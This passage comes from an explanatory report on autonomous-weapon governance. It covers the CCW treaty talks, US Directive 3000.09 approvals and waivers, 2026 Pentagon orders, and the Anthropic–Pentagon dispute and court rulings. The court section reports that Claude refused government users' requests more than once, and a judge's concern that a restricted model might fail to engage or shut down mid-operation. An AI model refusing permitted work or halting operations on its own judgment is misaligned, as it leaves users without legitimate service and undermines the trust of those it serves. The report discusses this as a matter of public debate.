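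Opponents of a treaty also say that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Russia claimed at the preparatory meeting that these weapons could significantly reduce harm. This is plausible, because software doesn't get frightened or tired and a more precise weapon can carry less explosive, but the evidence from Ukraine is thin. Kateryna Bondar found that AI-guided drones need fewer attempts to hit a target, but a person has usually chosen that target, and an autonomous weapon also has to choose the right one. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia didn't even reach the gas station where it was supposed to choose a target. A cheap drone's failure is weak evidence of what a better weapon could do, but governments that use greater precision as an argument ought to show test results.

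India also objected that rules should not stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. Its delegate pointed out that states face different threats, and a country with a hostile neighbour gives up more by disarming. The opponents' best argument is probably that rivals would not comply. Nobody has a reliable way to check whether a small drone can choose its own targets, so a state that obeyed a ban could face autonomous weapons without having any of its own.

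That argument is weaker against rules that a state would benefit from keeping whatever its rivals do. An army, for example, has reason to want predictable weapons because an unpredictable one may attack the army's own soldiers. The argument is also a reason to work on verification, which states have barely discussed in public. Varella reports that Pakistan's delegate made a related point about the talks in March, saying that states should ask whether safeguards can meet today's challenges, regardless of whether the words already appear in humanitarian law.

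### Ways around the veto

States that want a treaty can pursue one in at least three ways without waiting for Russia to agree. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, and Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, had also pointed to a procedural option if consensus failed. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, if it includes at least 18, can call a conference to consider a new protocol. But the conference has to adopt the protocol the same way as the original convention, which negotiators adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia might therefore be unable to stop the talks from starting but still able to block the protocol.

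The General Assembly decides by vote, so no state has a veto there. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 states in favour. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Nine states abstained, including Iran, Saudi Arabia and China. A French researcher quoted in The Straits Times called China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The full Assembly votes after the committee, and a resolution of this kind is not binding even if the Assembly adopts it.

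The 163 votes in the General Assembly are impressive but easy to overrate. A month earlier, only 76 states had publicly supported moving to negotiations in the CCW. This is partly because the General Assembly has 65 more members than the CCW. Voting for a resolution also commits a government to very little, while joining a treaty could mean cancelling a weapons programme.

The General Assembly can adopt treaties as well as make appeals. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. China abstained at the time but joined the treaty in 2020, while Russia has never signed it. Supporters of a treaty can therefore get around a veto quickly if they have a text ready, but supporters of a treaty on autonomous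 weapons do not yet have one.

Finally, willing states could negotiate a separate treaty outside the United Nations, as they did with antipersonnel mines. Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people from these weapons now have to look outside the CCW. Several governments disagree. South Africa wants negotiations but warned that moving them elsewhere would deepen divisions. Singapore's delegate said a binding treaty without the states most able to develop and use these weapons would "hardly be considered effective".

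### Would a treaty without the main military powers change the number of builders?

Singapore is right about the leading builders. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against even a call for negotiations, and China abstained. All four can already build autonomous weapons, and a treaty they refuse to join would not take away their designs, factories or engineers. Türkiye, the main exporter of armed drones, does not want the expert group's work to lead to a binding instrument either.

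However, a ban could still reduce the number of future builders. Somebody has already built these weapons, so the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is no longer very informative. The number of additional builders is a better measure. Suppose that 100 states do not have autonomous weapons and that each has a 20% chance of building one within ten years. On average, 20 of them would do so. If 70 of these states join a ban that halves their chance, the average falls to 13.

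This example favors the treaty by assuming that the states that join want the weapon as much as those that stay out. Suppose instead that the 70 members had only a 5% chance and the 30 others had a 55% chance. The average without a treaty would still be 20, but halving the members' chance would reduce it only to about 18. The second case is probably closer to the truth. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have just left the mine ban because they fear Russia, and they have the same reason to stay out of an autonomous weapons ban that Russia will not accept.

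A treaty could also reduce demand for exports. If a country that buys Turkish or Chinese drones joined, it would have to refuse versions that select their own targets, even if the supplier's government allowed the sale. But a software update can add autonomy, so the buyer could keep drones that need only one update to become prohibited. The treaty would not bind armed groups, although members could agree to prosecute anyone who supplies them.

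A treaty's effect on the concentration of power depends on which states give up which weapons. If mostly smaller states join, the largest military powers will hold a greater share of the world's autonomous weapons, and the states that join will lose access to a cheap weapon that might help a small country resist a large one. Most other governments would then depend more on the decisions of the largest powers, though no single actor would decide for everyone, since at least four rival powers would keep the capability.

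All of this assumes the treaty bans development or possession. A treaty that only regulated use, like the September elements, would change the number of builders much less. Willing states negotiating by themselves could restore what Russia and the United States removed. Ireland's delegate said most parties still consider the lost parts of the June draft relevant. These states could also add the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons designed to target people, the kind many armies may be most willing to give up.

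## Do governments' own review procedures stop one official from deciding?

Russia argued in the treaty talks that each government should choose its own methods of human control. Without a binding treaty, that is roughly what happens now, so whether one official can decide depends largely on each government's own rules. US Directive 3000.09, one of the most detailed public procedures, can stop a general or a programme manager from fielding an autonomous weapon on their own authority. But it can't stop the president, and probably not the defence secretary either, because they have power over everyone whose approval it requires.

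The US Defense Department first issued the directive in 2012, and the current public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Neither version bans autonomous weapons. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive didn't require a "human in the loop" either. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the officials who review a weapon decide what is appropriate.

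### Which weapons need senior review

A new autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials unless its intended use fits one of these exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator can intervene and they target only objects, such as missiles
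- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a drone

The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons at all.

The automatic guns that protect American warships fit the exemption for defending crewed ships. A sentry gun that chose which people to shoot would not, because the exemption covers only weapons that target objects. Senior review therefore concentrates on weapons that attack people or are used offensively, which are generally more dangerous to civilians.

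The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the easiest to apply too broadly because it depends on what a weapon's designers intend. The chair of the CCW's expert group, by contrast, said that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do. The Bullfrog turret, whose software prevents it from firing until a person approves, would presumably be exempt. If an update later let it fire by itself, it would need senior review as a modified weapon, but the review would start only when the organisation that wanted the update submitted the turret. Programmes are supposed to document why they claim an exemption, but no outsider decides whether they qualify.

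Review also comes fairly late. Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can do research and build prototypes before they need senior approval. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding. By the time a senior official can refuse, the United States may already be able to build the weapon, and a refusal wouldn't remove that ability.

### Who approves, and who can waive the review

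| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Start formal development | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Field the weapon | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Waive either review | Deputy secretary, if any one of these four officials asks |
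| Develop or field an exempt weapon | Officials in the ordinary acquisition process |

Before development, the approvers check that the weapon will keep to the area and time its commander intends, and will otherwise stop or request an operator's input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they look at results from tests under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures. They also need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

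These requirements are more specific than what the CCW group agreed in September 2026. For example, they require a new review if an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, while the CCW group dropped its provision for reviewing weapons again after they are modified.

All three approvers must agree, so any one of them can block a weapon. If they judged independently and each wrongly approved a harmful weapon 15.9% of the time, as in the earlier example, all three would approve it about 0.4% of the time. Sales to other countries go through a separate process, so approval for American use doesn't determine how many foreign armies get the weapon.

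The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit for a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this among the loopholes that remain from the 2012 version. Some waivers would be reasonable, because soldiers facing a new kind of drone attack can't wait months for three signatures. However, governments are also most tempted to use poorly tested weapons in an emergency.

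### Are the approvers independent?

The Pentagon's approvers may judge a weapon somewhat independently. The vice chairman is a military officer and the under secretaries are civilians with different responsibilities, so they may notice different problems. But the same working group supports all of them, and its members must be government employees or serving members of the armed forces. If the group misses a fault, the approvers may well miss it too.

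The approvers' superiors can overrule or remove them. The defence secretary has authority over the whole department, and the president can dismiss the deputy secretary and all four approvers. In February 2025, President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Q. Brown, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. As far as is publicly known, the dismissals had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, but they give officials a reason to hesitate before refusing a weapon the president wants.

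A refusal could still have some effect, because dismissing an approver takes time and attracts attention, and the dismissed official can talk to Congress. The Senate also has to confirm these officials, so it has some influence over who they are, though not over any particular weapon.

The requirement for three approvals lasts only as long as the department's leaders want it, because the department can change the directive as well as the officials who sign off. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version, and a successor could approve one that requires fewer signatures or none.

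### Has senior review ever stopped a weapon?

There is no public evidence that senior review has ever stopped or changed a weapon. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review.

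Developers may also have kept an operator in charge of target selection to avoid the review. If so, the directive influenced designs without anyone rejecting one. But the armed forces may not yet have wanted weapons that select targets without an operator, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States is not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. That must exclude defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun, which Hicks has cited as an example of autonomy in use for decades.

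Even less information has been available since the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon, asked repeatedly about reviews, declined to discuss them for any particular weapon. One senior official said that reviews under the new version had begun but that the details were classified. Secrecy about an individual weapon is understandable, because an enemy could use the details. Publishing only the numbers of weapons approved, rejected and exempted by waiver would reveal much less, and would let outsiders see whether reviewers ever reject a weapon.

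The best outside evidence about compliance covers a related set of guidelines. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least initial steps to follow six principles from a 2021 memo on responsible AI. But officials on four of the projects said their requirements weren't aligned with those principles, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

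The survey was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so it doesn't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. But the directive requires approvers to check AI weapons against the department's responsible AI policy, and the survey suggests they may lack good advice. The division that teaches officials about the guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled only three posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

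### New orders in 2026

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised version seems to have been published by early December, although the Pentagon may have issued one privately. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide to who must approve a weapon.

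The memorandum doesn't require the Pentagon to remove any approver. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for reliable and controllable AI, and it requires standard testing methods within 120 days. Better tests could make reviews more useful. The annual review could tighten or loosen the directive.

The memorandum is clearer about people outside the government. Companies must not be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or to make major changes to it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. According to the introduction to a commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz, this rule refers to companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and observers largely consider it a response to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The memorandum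 leaves accountability with the military chain of command instead of external regulators, according to the same introduction. Trump also used the memorandum to rescind the previous one on AI in national security and its guidance, so one president's restrictions may not outlast his term.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the new version. Its report, republished by NDTV, describes an expected shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine's chapter on the future suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

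A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes the future. However, the official promised more than the directive requires, and it is easier to abandon a practice than to change a written rule.

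Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that starts its own attacks while a person monitors it still counts as autonomous and would need senior review unless it was purely defensive. The doctrine therefore doesn't reduce the number of people who must agree, but it gives planners a reason to propose more weapons that require this review.

A memo Hegseth signed in September puts more direct pressure on reviewers, but only for defences against drones. Many of these weapons are exempt from senior review, so legal and safety reviews are the main checks on them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. If an official hasn't answered within 30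 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

Delay can be deadly when drones are attacking a base, as the deaths of three American soldiers in Jordan showed. But reviewers who have to justify every refusal, and apparently not every approval, will be more likely to approve doubtful cases, even though the same number of people must still agree.

### A single manager for drones

On 29 June 2026, Hegseth put most of the Pentagon's uncrewed systems under a single manager. His memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), covers small and medium drones, ground robots, most uncrewed boats, and software for autonomy and swarms, but excludes current major acquisition programmes. The manager reports to the deputy secretary and decides whether programmes in the portfolio can move from one stage to the next, unless the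 secretary or deputy gives that decision to someone else.

Before this change, the armed services had more say over their own programmes. One manager can now direct all of those programmes, so if that manager wrongly favours one kind of drone, the whole department could follow. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, to the extent the law allows, so one more person can stop a weapon. The memo doesn't abolish the approvals in Directive 3000.09, so an autonomous weapon that needs senior review should still need all three signatures.

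But the new reporting lines make those signatures less independent. The under secretary for acquisition, whose approval a weapon needs before fielding, must now help the manager buy uncrewed systems. The manager reports to the deputy secretary, who is therefore responsible both for getting drones to the armed forces quickly and for deciding when to waive the review. Hegseth wrote in his memo to the department that "speed of execution is paramount".

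The manager also gains influence over the rules and what outsiders learn. The under secretary for policy still leads on policy but must coordinate any changes to autonomy policy with the manager. The manager can decide what information about the portfolio is secret and leads discussions with Congress about the portfolio's programmes.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army or Navy, and planners intend to discuss acquisition powers with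 Congress.

A military command normally fights with weapons that other organisations have bought. If the new command could buy its own, a commander who wanted an autonomous weapon would need fewer people to agree before requesting senior review. Special Operations Command already has similar powers, and the directive requires its commander to submit weapons for approval, as the armed services do. The new commander would probably have to do the same. The three approvals would then remain, but fewer people might examine a proposal before senior review.

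The new command needs authorisation from Congress, so legislators have a chance to set conditions. But under the fallback in the planners' memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the legislation. He can't delegate powers he doesn't have, but he could set up much of the organisation this way, leaving Congress with less to bargain with.

### What Congress can check

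Unlike the approvers, members of Congress don't work for the president. They could forbid a weapon, refuse to pay for it or require approval from someone outside the Pentagon. So far they have mainly required information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Some legislators may therefore know more about senior reviews than the public does.

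The act for fiscal 2026 added a duty to report waivers. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, says the section amends the earlier reporting requirement. Each report must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long officials expect it to last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The institute LawAI lists the waiver provision among the act's most important AI provisions.

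A deputy secretary who has to explain a waiver to Congress may use waivers more carefully, because legislators can hold hearings or cut the programme's funding. But the waiver doesn't need Congress's approval. None of these provisions makes funding conditional on a completed review. If no money could be spent on fielding an autonomous weapon until all three approvers had signed, the deputy secretary alone couldn't waive their approval.

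Two Senate bills from 2026 would put more of the policy into law. S. 4697, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. S. 4656 defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same words as Directive 3000.09. Because the Pentagon can rewrite its directive but not a statute, either bill would make some changes harder for the executive branch to reverse.

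### Legal weapons reviews in other countries

Most countries have agreed to review the legality of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can direct it at a military target, and whether a treaty already bans it.

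More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but the number known to conduct regular reviews is usually put at about 20. Nobody has a complete list because the protocol doesn't require states to publish their procedures or results. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not parties, but the United States has conducted legal reviews since 1974. Directive 3000.09 requires one for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review.

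Autonomous weapons are difficult to review because their behaviour depends on software and surroundings. A lawyer can examine one bullet and expect others of the same type to behave the same way, but a drone's target-recognition software may work well in open country and badly in a city, and an update may change how it behaves. The lawyer therefore relies heavily on engineers' tests and has to repeat the review when the software changes.

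Britain and Sweden have made their review procedures public. In Britain, military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre review weapons at several stages of a purchase. They have legal training that most programme managers lack, but they are serving officers in the organisation that wants the weapon. Sweden has a standing delegation of experts in law, medicine, military affairs and technology. It can ask the agency proposing a weapon to change the design, consider an alternative or restrict how soldiers use the weapon.

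The Swedish reviewers are further from the people buying the weapon, so their approval is probably more independent than a British military lawyer's. But the government appoints them, and an agency that disagrees with them can appeal to the government. A cabinet determined to have a weapon could therefore still overrule the reviewers, though it would have to decide as a cabinet, not through one minister acting privately.

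Article 36 reviewers also assess only whether a weapon can be used lawfully, not whether it should be built. They can approve a cheap autonomous drone because a careful army could use it lawfully, even if armed groups would soon copy it. No such review is publicly confirmed to have stopped an autonomous weapon, but governments normally keep the results secret, so outsiders would probably not hear of one.

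Reviewers may also approve a weapon that governments later ban. In 1988, US Army lawyers concluded that soldiers could lawfully use lasers against people. The army kept developing its rifle-mounted laser until 1995, when the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers.

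## Does it matter if a company or its engineers refuse?

Every official who must approve an American autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 answers to the president, but the private companies that make much of the software armed forces use do not. A company's refusal to supply a capability keeps the buyer from getting it only if no other supplier can and will provide it. Otherwise, the refusal may still delay the buyer, cost it money or leave it with a worse product. It may also set a precedent for other suppliers.

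Suppose a weapon needs software that scores at least 70 on a reliability test, and the company whose software scores 75 refuses to sell. If a willing rival's software scores 72, the army gets software that scores three points lower and loses the time it takes to switch. If the best willing rival scores 66 and improves by two points a month, the refusal delays the weapon by two months. A refusal prevents the weapon only if no willing supplier ever reaches 70 and the army can't write the software itself.

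A refusal has the most effect when one company is far ahead of the others, but that is also when the risk of one decision-maker determining the outcome is highest.

### Anthropic's two limits

The best-documented refusal by an AI company comes from the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

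Both limits were contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the government's version of Claude, and it couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The limits did not seem to worry the Pentagon at first, since they were in force when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI models, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael by email that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

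In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

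Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to defence. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. As of September, no other American company had received this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

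The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to stop using Claude. According to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Claude supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* recounts that, the day after the supply chain designation became final, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

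### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in San Francisco on 27 August. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

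The results differ partly because the statutes do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares their wording.

| | Lin's case | D.C. Circuit's case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
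| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company an adversary. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute.

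Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so in her view it covers only hostile or deceptive acts. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reverses her position, describing her as arguing that Anthropic met the definition.

The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the wording of the statutes doesn't explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. She relied on remarks by Trump and Hegseth, and on a memo in which Michael cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason to rate it a greater risk. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. He pointed out that the department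 had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's advocacy for AI safety. The government could have had both motives, in which case the outcome depends largely on how much weight a judge gives each.

The judges also saw the technical danger differently. The majority noted that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas worried that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as a result (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The record in Lin's case includes one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

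The majority's worry is reasonable, since a customer can't know in advance everything a trained model will refuse. But this applies to every frontier model, and the government conceded in Lin's case that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. It had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal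 against Lin's earlier injunction was still open in October.

For now, defence contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work, but they can use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies can buy it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, observes that the government "only had to win once" to cause trouble for contractors who rely on Claude.

### Should a supplier have a say in how an army uses its product?

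The government's argument starts from accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not the chief executive of a software company. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor who can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

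A supplier's limits are also hard to apply in practice, because officers can't stop during an operation to ask its lawyers whether a use fits the contract. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether their contract covered one operation overseas. The majority opinion, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), raises the "deeply sobering prospect" of restricted models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

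Anthropic does not claim a right to make military decisions. Amodei wrote in February that these belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. On weapons, he argues that a manufacturer knows what its product can do safely and may decline to sell it for a job it would do badly. A company that makes aircraft tyres could similarly refuse to supply an aircraft too heavy for them. The objection to surveillance instead concerns the rights of the people watched, so it would remain even if Claude did the job perfectly.

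Henderson was concerned that the next contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The lawyers writing in National Law Review give the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. It too might count as a risk, because it can deny the government access.

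A government may choose its suppliers and a supplier may choose what to sell, so both sides can be right about the basic principle. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch away. They still dispute whether the government may also stop other companies from using Claude in their defence work. The government has a plausible reason to do so when Claude is part of a weapon that a contractor delivers, but a much weaker one when a contractor uses Claude to draft a proposal.

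Hegseth's two complaints are also hard to reconcile. He told Amodei that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department, and that he had many to choose from. But a supplier the buyer can easily replace has no veto. The accountability argument would be strongest against a company with no rival, because its terms would in effect become national policy.

An "all lawful uses" clause leaves most of the decision about autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, because no treaty or American statute bans them and the department can rewrite its own directive on them. Congress could change this, and anyone who thinks elected officials should decide has good reason to prefer a statute to a company's terms of service.

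The two sides may also be describing different terms. Michael said on CNBC in November that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which would be a serious problem for any defence contractor. But according to Lin, neither side disputed that Anthropic had dropped all but two of its restrictions.

### Who took Anthropic's place?

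The Pentagon found substitutes almost immediately. A few days before the February deadline, Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to supply its Grok models for classified systems and to allow all lawful uses of them. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order.

OpenAI also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said that its contract protected limits much like Anthropic's. The published part says that the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restricts the Pentagon very little, because the department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't always require a person to choose each target. After criticism, OpenAI added clearer language against domestic surveillance.

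OpenAI's technical limit may matter more. The company said the Pentagon would reach its models only through the cloud, so nobody could install one on a drone. A drone that has to work while the enemy jams its radio can't depend on a distant data centre. But a model in the cloud could help choose targets before a drone takes off.

Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep frontier models off classified networks. It did force the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and accept models that it had presumably liked less, since Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". The refusal may also have helped to secure the limits in OpenAI's contract, because OpenAI was negotiating while the dispute was in the news.

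The refusal probably had even less effect on who can build autonomous weapons, because small drones don't need a frontier model. An army that wanted one could use an open-weight model, even if every American frontier developer refused. Terms of use do little to prevent this once a company has published a model's parameters. In 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese army described a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama, whose terms prohibited military use at the time.

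Even if no rival can replace a supplier that refuses, a government may try to force it to sell. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act this way but never did, so the courts have not decided whether the act would let him compel a company to supply a model without its safety restrictions.

Anthropic estimates that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That sum is about 400 times the most it could have earned from the July 2025 agreement. Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its customers are not armies. A start-up that sells only to the Pentagon would probably go bankrupt if it refused, so other companies may conclude from the case that only rich companies can refuse.

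### Google and Project Maven

Google faced a similar decision in 2018. It was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon project started in 2017 that used machine learning to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Several thousand Google employees signed a letter arguing that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons.

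The protest led Google to leave Maven, but the project continued. Other contractors took over, most prominently Palantir, a data-analysis company that welcomed the work. By February 2024 the US military was using Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking its suggestions. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the maximum value of Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Any delay caused by Google's departure was too short to be obvious from outside.

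Google removed its promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. The post referred to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. In 2018, Hassabis and more than 2,000 other people had pledged not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. The removal of Google's promise doesn't break his personal pledge, but it shows how a person's public position can shift when rivals go ahead.

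OpenAI also moved toward military work. Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril, an American arms company, on defences against drones. Each company that returned to military work gave the Pentagon another substitute, which made staying out more expensive and less useful for the remaining companies.

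### A university and six robot makers

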